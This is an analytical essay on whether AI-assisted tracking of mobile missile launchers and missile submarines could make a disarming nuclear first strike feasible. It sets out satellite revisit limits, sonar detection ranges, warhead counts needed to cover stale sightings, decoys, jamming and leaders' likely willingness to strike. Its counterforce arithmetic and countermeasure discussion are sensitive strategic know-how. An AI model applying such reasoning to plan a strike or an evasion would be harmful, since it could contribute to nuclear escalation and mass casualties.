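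Revisit time is the time between one satellite look at a place and the next. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7 kilometres a second, so it crosses a region 1,000 kilometres wide in under two and a half minutes and must then circle the Earth before it can look again. Following a moving truck continuously therefore takes a large fleet of satellites.

Thomas MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* (2021), an MIT doctoral thesis, simulated radar satellites passing over moving missile launchers, estimated how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position, and calculated how large an attack would be needed to cover that uncertainty. A system able to track the launchers would need 50 or more satellites, cost a few hundred billion dollars, and be vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI-assisted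 research could cut the cost of such systems by orders of magnitude. Even a tenfold cut would bring the price down to tens of billions, which the United States or China could afford, but the cheap countermeasures would still work.

Image-recognition software also has to pick launchers out of ordinary traffic. It might examine a million large vehicles in a day, 100 of which are launchers. If it recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher, it will flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be correct.

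Checking every alarm with a second, equally accurate sensor whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would leave about 98 launchers and one truck. This is why analysts expect so much from combining sensors. The benefit shrinks if both sensors make the same mistakes. For example, a full-size metal dummy might fool both a radar and a camera.

Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist in California, asked in Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much data "with very high reliability" and deliver it in time for people to act.

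### How quickly a sighting goes stale

A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away ten minutes after a satellite spots it. If it could go in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour it is 36 times as large.

The table shows how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the whole circle if each one destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because the blasts would have to overlap to leave no gaps.

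| Time since the sighting | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 314 square km | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 square km | 100 |
| 60 minutes | 11,310 square km | 400 |

Attacking 100 widely scattered launchers would take at least 1,100 warheads if the sightings were ten minutes old, and would take 10,000 if they were half an hour old. The United States deploys roughly 1,800 warheads.

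Roads narrow the search. Ten minutes after it was last seen, a launcher confined to a single road would be somewhere on a 20-kilometre stretch, which four warheads could cover. After an hour, the stretch would be 120 kilometres long and would take 20 warheads. Real road networks branch, so the true number lies between those for a single road and for open ground. A parked launcher is even easier to target because it stays where it was last seen.

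AI could make the most difference by shortening the time between a satellite taking an image and the warhead arriving. Suppose analysts need 30 minutes to find a launcher in the image and software needs five. If the missile then flies for ten minutes, the total delay falls from 40 minutes to 15, and the area the launcher could be in shrinks from about 5,000 square kilometres to 700. If the missile flies for 30 minutes, the area shrinks only from about 11,300 square kilometres to 3,800. According to The Cipher Brief, combining government surveillance feeds has already cut the time needed to pass on some intelligence from days to hours or even minutes. Further gains from faster software will be small unless the weapons also arrive sooner or can change course in flight.

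An attacker with plenty of warheads can make up for imprecise tracking. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But he thought an attack might still destroy the missiles because the American arsenal was so large.

The attacker's best chance may come when the launchers are parked. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime. A surprise attack could hit them at known locations, leaving only a handful of submarines at sea to find. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale expects leaders to need at least 15 to assess a warning and order retaliation. The attacker would then need to track moving launchers only if the defender had raised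 its alert level. Keeping every launcher in garrison is a serious weakness in peacetime, but the defender can fix it quickly by keeping some on patrol.

### Launcher hunts in war

In January 1991, soon after the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq, Iraqi crews started firing Scud missiles at Israel from trucks in the western desert. Coalition commanders diverted hundreds of strike sorties to hunt the launchers, an effort that Breaking Defense calls largely fruitless. Patrolling aircrews spotted launchers 42 times but could aim well enough to release a weapon on only eight of those occasions. The US Air Force's later survey of the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

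Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that a similar hunt would go much better with modern radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and equipment for intercepting signals. They still considered finding hidden mobile missiles a major challenge.

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 supported both parts of that judgement. The Israeli military estimated that it destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in 12 days, a far better result than in 1991. Yet Iran kept firing until the ceasefire, and one of its last missiles killed four people in Beersheba. The estimate implies that Israel destroyed an average of about 6 percent of the remaining launchers each day. That rate usefully limits damage in a conventional war, but a nuclear attacker would need to destroy all the launchers before their crews could fire. The estimate also does not show how much of the result was due to AI rather than drones,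 spies and pilots.

Israel controlled the air over much of western Iran, so its aircraft and drones could watch a road for hours and strike soon after a launcher appeared. Russia and China have far stronger air defences, which an attacker would have to fight through before it could patrol like that. By then it would have lost any surprise, and the defender would have dispersed its launchers or used them. Without control of the air, an attacker would have to rely mainly on satellites and long-range missiles, with the delays worked out above.

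Iraqi and Iranian crews also gave away their positions each time they fired, because a launch produces a bright plume. In a disarming strike, the attacker has to find every launcher before it fires, so success against Iran probably overstates how well the same methods would work against a nuclear force. Kemp's *Countering Mobile Missiles* recommends attacking the whole system behind a launcher, including its command and supplies, both before and after it fires. This makes sense in a long conventional war, but cutting off supplies would not stop a nuclear missile that was already loaded and ready.

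### Listening for submarines

Passive sonar picks up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. This gives a direction but not a reliable distance, so the searcher has to manoeuvre and work out the position from how the direction changes. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, which also works against a very quiet submarine. However, the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives it time to leave.

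*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) gives the most detailed public assessment of how well these methods work. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare research since 1985, draws partly on a Chinese navy study that predicted how far away American passive sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific.

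| American sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly, so the shorter detection ranges matter most. Covering the width of the strait would take two seabed arrays at the longest detection range for a slow submarine and 25 at the shortest.

Detection ranges vary so widely because sound travels differently from place to place and season to season. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, the island where China bases some of its missile submarines, a small change in direction can make sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker by the time it arrives. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, has been growing about tenfold every decade as shipping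 increases. Stefanick notes that such differences can reduce detection ranges more than decades of work on making submarines quieter. Warming seas will also change how sound travels, and therefore how well submarines can hide, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024).

### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft flying low overhead can detect this from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 6 kilometres it is 216 times fainter than at 1 kilometre. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could detect it at that range. Stefanick replies that a detector this sensitive would be very easy to fool with decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic trace. Submarines also produce electric fields, but these fade into natural noise within tens of metres.

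A moving submarine leaves a wake of turbulent water that can spread to the surface. Radar satellites can sometimes see the resulting ripples, and both superpowers put a lot of effort into this method from the 1970s onwards. It works best when the submarine is moving fast at shallow depth and the sea is calm. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly and stay deep, and Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably track them.

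A satellite could in principle find a submarine by firing blue-green laser pulses into the sea and detecting the reflection from the hull, because blue-green light penetrates water better than radar does. But clouds block the light, and they cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Stefanick calculates that the satellite would also have to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to hit a submarine often enough to detect it. Any other object about 10 metres across would set off a false alarm.

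In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, MIT researcher Eli Sanchez surveyed the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. Sanchez found that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that limit detection today, and that satellites and lasers would need technical advances far beyond what looks plausible in the foreseeable future.

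### What AI can add under water

Of the technologies assessed in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) judged that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve the detection of missile submarines. He called the gains evolutionary and thought it highly unlikely that a threat to the submarines would appear in the coming decades.

AI improves detection by learning to distinguish a submarine's sound from those of ships, whales and waves. Any detector must still trade missed targets against false alarms, as in Schelling's seagull example. Searching a large area may require millions of detection decisions every hour, so even a tiny error rate can produce many false alarms. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but it cannot recover a sound completely lost in background noise.

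Each sensor in a submarine-detection network normally processes its own recordings and sends a short report on whether it has detected a submarine. A central computer could instead collect the raw recordings from every sensor and search them together for a weak signal that moves across the sensors as a submarine would. This finds quieter submarines and produces fewer false tracks, but it requires sending huge amounts of data through the sea, where radio does not work and a loud acoustic message would reveal the sensor.

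A central computer must also group the detections that come from the same submarine. With too many false alarms, it combines unrelated noises into convincing tracks of submarines that do not exist. Stefanick explains that beyond a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. This limits what AI can do, because a more capable model would have the same shortage of information.

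The Pentagon cleared Stefanick's paper for release in February 2024, so his review of AI methods predates much progress. He found that neural networks worked best when combined with knowledge of ocean physics, and that they still performed worse when signals were weak. Today's models could probably design better sonar software than the software he reviewed. They might also find a new way to detect submarines. Winter-Levy raised this possibility on 80,000 Hours and said it was hard to assess in advance. But a new method would need sensors in the water or in orbit, and building those takes much longer than writing software.

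Graham and Singer's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a five-layer network of sensors that China is building from the seabed to space. During exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared information about the sea and the positions of ships and aircraft in real time. This showed that the two navies could link their data, but not that they could find an American missile submarine. In February 2026 the political scientist Michael Horowitz told a US government commission that China was enormously expanding its undersea forces. Horowitz's *China’s Undersea Strategy* (2026) called the expansion arguably the most consequential by any country since the Cold War.

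### How long a submarine search would take

Stefanick estimates how long ten American attack submarines would need to find five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. The five boats patrol an area of 3 million square kilometres, and he generously assumes that the Americans know which fifth of the area each boat is in. Two attack submarines search each fifth at 10 kilometres an hour, detecting everything within 10 kilometres, with no false alarms and no resistance.

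If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they can move into water that the hunters have already checked, it takes about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding a given submarine. The chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after about 180 days.

If AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometres, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise to about 45 percent. The Americans would have to search nearly 300 times faster than in Stefanick's example to have a 95 percent chance of finding them all in a single day. American submarines are even harder to find, because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

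The Americans could avoid the search by following each boat from the moment it leaves port, as they did during the Cold War. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage in quietness that made this possible. It also had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. In a crisis over Taiwan, the navy would want to use many of those 50 to sink Chinese ships and protect American ones.

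The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and trail missile submarines. Stefanick's main objection is that the drones would have to communicate with each other, because an underwater drone lacks the endurance to follow a submarine for a whole patrol and would have to hand over to another one nearby. If drones can signal each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. Doubling the signalling range would cut the number to 25,000, but a louder signal is easier for the submarine to hear. AI might make each drone cheaper and more independent, which would weaken Stefanick's argument about cost more than his argument about detection.

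### Decoys, jamming and attacks on the trackers

Defenders can use much of the same technology. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected seas near home, where they can easily lay sensors and mines and refuel drones. They can use active sonar freely there because they do not mind being heard. They can also collect years of recordings from the same waters, which makes their AI more accurate than a visiting enemy's. Stefanick therefore expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and thinks they will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

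An attack submarine searching these waters is itself a target. If the defender's sensors are three times as likely as the attack submarine to detect the other side first, they will do so in 75 percent of encounters. A missile submarine can also lead a hidden pursuer past seabed sensors that can detect it, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

Decoys make the search longer. The simplest is an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a large drone, the Surrogat-V, that imitates a submarine and can travel about 1,400 kilometres. Stefanick could not confirm whether it works as advertised. AI could produce more varied and convincing fake sounds, but he thinks this would only improve on recordings that are already useful.

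MacDonald (2023) argued in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies had underestimated how well mobile launchers could survive because they assumed that crews would operate them badly. He argued that simple changes in how crews operate can keep the launchers safe today, and that technical countermeasures can protect them in the near future. A crew that knows when a satellite will pass can stay under cover until it has gone. Tunnels with several exits make it hard to tell where a launcher will emerge. A convincing decoy for each of 100 launchers would raise the minimum attack in the ten-minute example from 1,100 warheads to 2,200, which is more than the United States deploys.

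A defender can also jam radar satellites by drowning out the echoes with noise or by sending back false echoes that create imaginary targets. False echoes are difficult to produce because the jammer needs very accurate information about the satellite's position. Noise is easier to produce, but an attacker who sees it will know that someone is hiding something.

Destroying satellites or cutting their links to the ground would blind the tracking system more thoroughly. *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (Burdette 2025) distinguishes how much a military depends on satellites from how resilient those satellites are. A system for tracking launchers deep inside China would depend almost completely on satellites. Large fleets of small satellites are more resilient than a few expensive ones, since the attacker can lose several and keep tracking. But even a brief gap matters, because a launcher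 can travel 20 kilometres in 20 minutes. Undersea networks are vulnerable too. In 2021, someone cut cables in a Norwegian underwater surveillance system.

Pimpale accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but expects a country with a large lead in AI to develop countermeasures faster than its rival can adapt. He estimates that such a country could be ready for a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. His view is plausible where the countermeasure is software, such as a program that learns to recognise a new decoy. It is less convincing for tunnels and quieter submarines, because better software does not strengthen the signals that reach sensors from a launcher under rock or a quiet submarine.

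### Locating every weapon at once

A tracking system can find nearly every weapon at some point and still be unfit for a disarming strike. Suppose an attacker knows where each of 100 mobile launchers is 95 percent of the time. At any given moment it can locate 95 of them on average, but if the gaps in tracking are independent, it knows where all 100 are less than 1 percent of the time.

An attacker that can choose its moment is better off than this suggests. If the set of weapons it can locate changes every hour, all 100 launchers will be visible at once for about one hour a week. If the target country also had ten submarines, each of which the attacker could locate half of the time, all 110 weapons would be visible at once for about one hour in 20 years. That wait would fall to less than two weeks if the attacker could locate each submarine 95 percent of the time, as it can each launcher.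 Better submarine tracking would therefore change the odds far more than better launcher tracking.

The attacker would also have to recognise the right hour and strike before it ended. A false track could make it think it had found a submarine that was actually elsewhere. It also would not count launchers it had never known about as missing.

If an attacker failed to find a few launchers, missile defences could still stop their warheads. Pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. By his figures, the United States now has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each of ten incoming warheads and the misses were independent, it would have about a 66 percent chance of stopping them all, and only four interceptors would be left. A single surviving submarine could carry many more than ten warheads.

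An attacker could not test the whole system in advance. It could practise on its own submarines and check some of its tracks when enemy boats returned to port. But it could not rehearse hundreds of simultaneous nuclear attacks against an enemy trying to escape, or practise against decoys and jammers the enemy was saving for a war.

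## What analysts expect leaders to do if hidden forces are exposed

As far as anyone outside government knows, no adviser has ever told a leader that AI has found all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Analysts therefore base their predictions of how a leader would respond on past crises, the habits of governments and estimates of where technology is going. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warned that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Lack of access does not explain his warning, since he worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024.

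There seems to be no published survey of nuclear specialists on how likely a leader would be to order a disarming strike that had good odds of success. Forecasts exist only for the technology, and they conflict. Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years, while Govind Pimpale thinks a country with a big enough lead in AI could be ready to strike within two to five years. Experts have also badly underestimated the pace of AI. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher expected that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, but by 2026 AI had made discoveries in mathematics. Forecasters could likewise be underestimating how soon submarines can be found, although finding them also requires sensors in the water or in orbit.

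### The case that leaders would hold back

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani make the fullest case for restraint. Lalwani, who used to direct technology and national security policy at the White House, told 80,000 Hours that she found it hard to imagine a state being completely certain that it had located every enemy weapon and seen through every decoy and trick.

This doubt would best restrain opportunistic leaders who were only slightly tempted to strike. Suppose an AI system reports a 99 percent chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system is badly wrong, in which case a strike would have only an even chance of working. The president's estimate of success is about 94 percent. If C, the attacker's loss even from a successful strike, is a twentieth of the damage from retaliation, the perceived chance of enemy attack needed to justify a strike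 rises from 6 percent to about 11 percent. A frightened president might easily pass either threshold. In peacetime, the same doubt would roughly double the prize needed to justify a strike, from about 6 to 12 percent of the damage from retaliation.

Winter-Levy also expects political and institutional limits to last longer than technical ones. Even if a breakthrough came overnight, a government would have to test the new system and rewrite its war plans. Leaders would also worry about legitimacy and public support. He thinks nobody can know how long these limits would last, and that their duration would vary greatly between leaders.

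Some of these limits are temporary, because testing eventually ends and a president will have fewer doubts about a system that has passed its tests. Over the long run, the case for restraint depends on moral and political objections. Winter-Levy's main precedent for these is the American nuclear monopoly, but leaders then also doubted that they could win. Short of an actual strike, the best evidence against his view would be a leader who trusted such a system and ordered preparations to use it outside a crisis.

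### Deception as well as detection

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, gives a different reason to expect deterrence to survive: AI may be more useful for hiding weapons than for finding them. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) explains that the data may be false and that a computer needs some prior theory about which reports to ignore. If that theory is wrong, more data may not help.

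The other problem is the amount of computing required. Each uncertain report can double the number of possible pictures of the battlefield, so 20 reports can produce about a million combinations and 40 can produce about a trillion. Extra data can rule out many of these, but Geist argues that the computing needed to combine all the data can grow faster than anyone can supply it.

Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford, points out that this result applies to the worst case. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer takes far less computing. Winter-Levy was also not sure he would go as far as Geist. But an approximate answer is much less useful for a disarming strike than for most military tasks. A commander who finds nine of ten enemy tanks has done well, but if one of ten missile submarines is missed, it could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

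Geist's argument about deception is stronger than his argument about computing because it does not require any problem to be unsolvable. A state knows its own forces better than its enemy does, so it can test deceptions on them in private. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fake media with false signals and radar deception. Geist would probably be wrong if attackers could keep finding nearly everything in realistic exercises against defenders who also used AI.

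Deception can also be dangerous, because false signals that hide a launcher could convince an enemy that the launcher is preparing to fire. More broadly, according to the publisher's summary of Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty*, AI could have a huge effect on stability even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable.

### How far the other side addresses willingness

Analysts who think AI could make a disarming strike possible write mostly about capability. Pimpale describes his article as primarily a technical assessment. In his longer study, he names two limits that depend on the attacker's willingness: how many enemy civilians it would kill, and whether it would accept losing "a city or two". He suggests that authoritarian regimes and states already at war may be readier to accept losses. This is plausible, but it is a guess about leaders, not a finding of his technical analysis.

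In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, writes that AI combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space can now track moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers offer, which can show an insurer how a customer drives after an hour in a pub or whether a teenager has borrowed the car. The comparison fits launchers on roads better than submarines. Even for launchers it is limited, because drivers install the app willingly to get a discount, while a missile crew has good reason to leave its phones behind. Bracken's claim about submarines also goes well beyond the public evidence on sonar and satellites.

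In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) discuss a prediction by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that superintelligent AI could locate a rival's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure about this, noting that nuclear weapons are simple machines that nobody can hack directly and that physics limits how far a submarine's noise carries. But they suggest that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, might want to attack before its rivals could build it too.

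This would be a preventive strike, and some analysts fear one by the other side. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites as an example an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Winter-Levy replies that leaders know what nuclear war looks like, but are much less sure how bad it would be to lose a race for advanced AI. That favours waiting, unless a leader comes to see losing the race as being as disastrous as nuclear war.

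Aschenbrenner's drones are a problem for the restraint view because they would not be nuclear weapons. A leader who would never order a nuclear first strike might order a conventional one on the same targets. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection that includes Horowitz's article, warns that an attacker using only conventional weapons might expect the victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear ones. That would remove part of C. The moral objections to using nuclear weapons would not apply, though the political objections to starting a war would remain.

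### Whether destroying 90 percent is enough

The dispute over damage limitation matters because AI is more likely to help an attacker find most of an arsenal than all of it. China has about 620 warheads, although not all can reach the United States. Destroying 90 percent would leave 62. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting, so they would stop about 24 warheads and 38 would get through. If the strike destroyed 99 percent, about six would remain. Firing seven interceptors at each would give about a 98 percent chance of stopping them all, if the misses were independent and decoys did not fool the defences. Going from 90 to 99 percent could therefore matter far more than going from 80 to 90.

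The surviving weapons might not be spread so evenly. If most of them were on one submarine, the attacker would face either very few warheads or a large salvo, depending on whether it had found that boat.

People who favour damage limitation tend to assume that fewer surviving weapons means proportionately less damage. Most academics doubt this, because the first few weapons to hit large cities do the most harm. The American war games of 1963 support the academics. When about a quarter as many Soviet weapons landed, estimated American deaths fell by only about a third. The table shows how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking first reduces the expected damage at home, if C is zero. The last column assumes that deaths keep falling at the 1963 rate as the number of weapons shrinks.

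| Share of enemy weapons destroyed | If damage falls in proportion | If damage falls as in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 51% |
| 99% | 1% | 26% |

The last column is a rough projection from a single comparison, and it probably overstates the harm from the last few weapons. It still shows why the two camps disagree so sharply. A leader who put the chance of an enemy attack at 30 percent and could destroy 90 percent of the enemy's weapons would strike according to the middle column but wait according to the last.

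In peacetime, when an attack seems very unlikely, waiting is the better choice in both columns at 90 percent. The ability to destroy most of an arsenal is therefore a poor reason to expect a surprise attack then. The danger is greater when a leader already thinks war is probable, as American planners assumed in 1961.

Supporters of damage limitation also argue that it helps to deter an enemy. A rival may find American threats to escalate more credible if it believes the United States could greatly reduce the damage from retaliation. Critics answer that the same belief would frighten the rival into preparing to fire sooner. Better tracking cannot settle how much damage a country would accept. Winter-Levy called that a political question and said the amount is very hard to define in advance because it depends on the leader and the stakes.

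### Hidden advances and temporary windows

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends largely on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. Suppose new software can locate a rival's mobile launchers, but the attacker needs 12 months to test it and write new war plans. The rival notices after six months and takes nine more to change how it hides the launchers. The attacker then has a three-month window. If spies had told the rival at once, it would have adapted before the attacker was ready. If the rival took two years to notice, the window would last 21 months.

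Better software is harder for a rival to notice than new satellites, and it could even come out of ordinary intelligence work. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations is taking "a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. The United States has already used AI for both in its operations in Iran. A government that looked for AI only in its rival's nuclear command system could miss the most important advance.

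Bracken doubts that any technical advantage will last very long, since rivals copy it or find a counter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a state may need to be many steps ahead in AI to dominate its rivals, and that spies could close the gap by stealing its models. Pimpale replies that a lead could grow, because the country with better AI could use it to make further improvements faster.

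A short window of advantage may be more dangerous than a long one. A leader who expects to keep an advantage for decades can wait for a better moment or hope never to need it, but one who expects to lose it within months has to decide sooner. Winter-Levy's point about slow institutions is most reassuring when the window is short, because it might close before anyone had finished the plans. But governments that already have counterforce plans, as the United States does, could start by adding better target lists to them.

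### Trusting a machine's findings

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a president who trusts AI too little to act on it. Horowitz expects trust to change over time, because people often have too much faith in a new technology at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn roughly what it can do. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous, because a military might believe that AI had given it a surveillance advantage and take more risks in a crisis.

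He supports this with experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. People monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its bad advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. Officials with little experience of AI may be the most prone to this mistake, since Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of it tended to be overconfident.

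Some evidence also points to too little trust. In a survey from about a decade ago, soldiers who called in air support preferred piloted aircraft to drones even when both could do the same things. A president might distrust an AI system's target list for similar reasons. But as leaders see AI perform well in conventional wars, their distrust may fade before anyone has tested the system against a nuclear power's best decoys. Success at finding Iranian launchers would be weak evidence that the system could find Russian submarines, although a president might not realize this.

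In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association worries about leaders under stress and points out that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. A president with ten minutes to decide, rather than weeks, could not ask outside experts to challenge the system's findings.

### What the exposed side could do

An exposed state can make itself harder to disarm, but many of the methods also make an accidental war more likely. Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second-strike forces to take the biggest risks with AI. He says automation might tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, and that autocrats may like it because they distrust their own soldiers. American officials, who are more confident in their forces, have sounded unenthusiastic about automation.

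Dispersing weapons is usually the safest choice, but it has risks. Launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash. Crews that use their radios less give an enemy fewer signals to intercept, but in a crisis their leaders may struggle to reach them with a correction or an order to stand down.

Launch on warning might fail if submarines fired from close by, because leaders would have little time to decide. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), an account of earlier work by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, says that states afraid of AI attacks on their command systems may cut steps needed to retaliate. With fewer steps, they would have fewer chances to catch a mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, signalling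 that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

AI might make launch on warning somewhat safer. Horowitz notes that leaders would have more time to think if software recognised a real launch sooner. But no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulations. Kimball would rather see the nuclear powers abandon plans for prompt retaliation. That is easier for a state whose weapons can survive an attack than for one that thinks it would lose them unless it launched quickly.

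Delegating launch authority to lower-ranking officers guards against an attack that kills the leader, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. Under Britain's more cautious arrangement, each missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The prime minister has already made the decision, and the commander has no reason to hurry.

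Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened states might go further and build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to cancel the launch. An attacker could not stop retaliation by cutting communications, but a long enough accidental breakdown would trigger a launch that the owner would not survive. If the system needed one message a day and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, with no backup, the chance of an accidental launch over ten years would be about 3.6 percent. A state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not stop that, but an enemy might doubt that any government would carry out the threat unless it faced its own destruction.

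A larger arsenal is less likely to go off by accident than an automatic one, and it directly lowers the attacker's chance of success. Which side can afford the competition depends on the relative prices of missiles and interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the exposed state can easily outbuild its rival. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse, assuming one interceptor per missile. But if the attacker needed four for each warhead or decoy, and each missile carried one warhead and ten cheap decoys that the attacker could not tell apart, stopping one missile would take 44 interceptors and cost $4.4 million, so the exposed state would still be ahead.

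The exposed state could instead try to slow its rival's AI programme. Pimpale lists sabotaging training runs and disrupting chip supplies, which could delay the rival, and attacking data centres, which would probably start a war. He thinks such measures would work only if the state used them before its rival had trained the most capable models. A state that waited for proof that its forces were exposed might therefore act too late, while one that acted on suspicion could provoke a war over a danger that did not exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nuclear powers could move towards hair-trigger alert merely because they believed their forces were exposed.

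A treaty would be safer, but Pimpale doubts that the leading state would accept limits that helped only its rival. China and the United States reached a more modest agreement in November 2024, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step, but Horowitz warns that states with vulnerable forces may be less willing to make the same promise because they have the most to gain from an automatic response.

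### Coercion without a strike

A state that could disarm its rival might get what it wanted by threatening to do so. Goldstein and Salib imagine the only country left with usable nuclear weapons demanding tribute or annexing territory. Pimpale thinks that if a state made this ability public, its rival might give in without a fight. Moral objections would restrain a state less from threatening a nuclear first strike than from launching one, because it would hope never to carry out the threat.

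Winter-Levy is more sceptical. As long as a few weapons could survive, he expects disputes to depend on which side cares more and will run greater risks. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make it do much against its will. This is good evidence about the limits of economic power against a nuclear-armed state, but weaker evidence about a state that knows it could lose all its nuclear weapons within hours. He also points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its enormous technological advantage. But in those wars it was trying to control a country, which is harder than forcing a government to give up an island or stop building missiles.

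Another weakness of threats based on AI tracking is that the rival has to believe them. Lonergan notes that secrecy makes it especially hard to demonstrate an AI capability. The stronger state could prove its claim by telling its rival where ten of the rival's launchers had been the previous night. The rival would then know that its hiding methods had failed and start changing them, but it still would not know whether its other launchers had been found. Keeping the capability secret would preserve the chance of a successful strike but give the stronger state no bargaining power, since a government that does not know its forces are exposed has no reason to make concessions.
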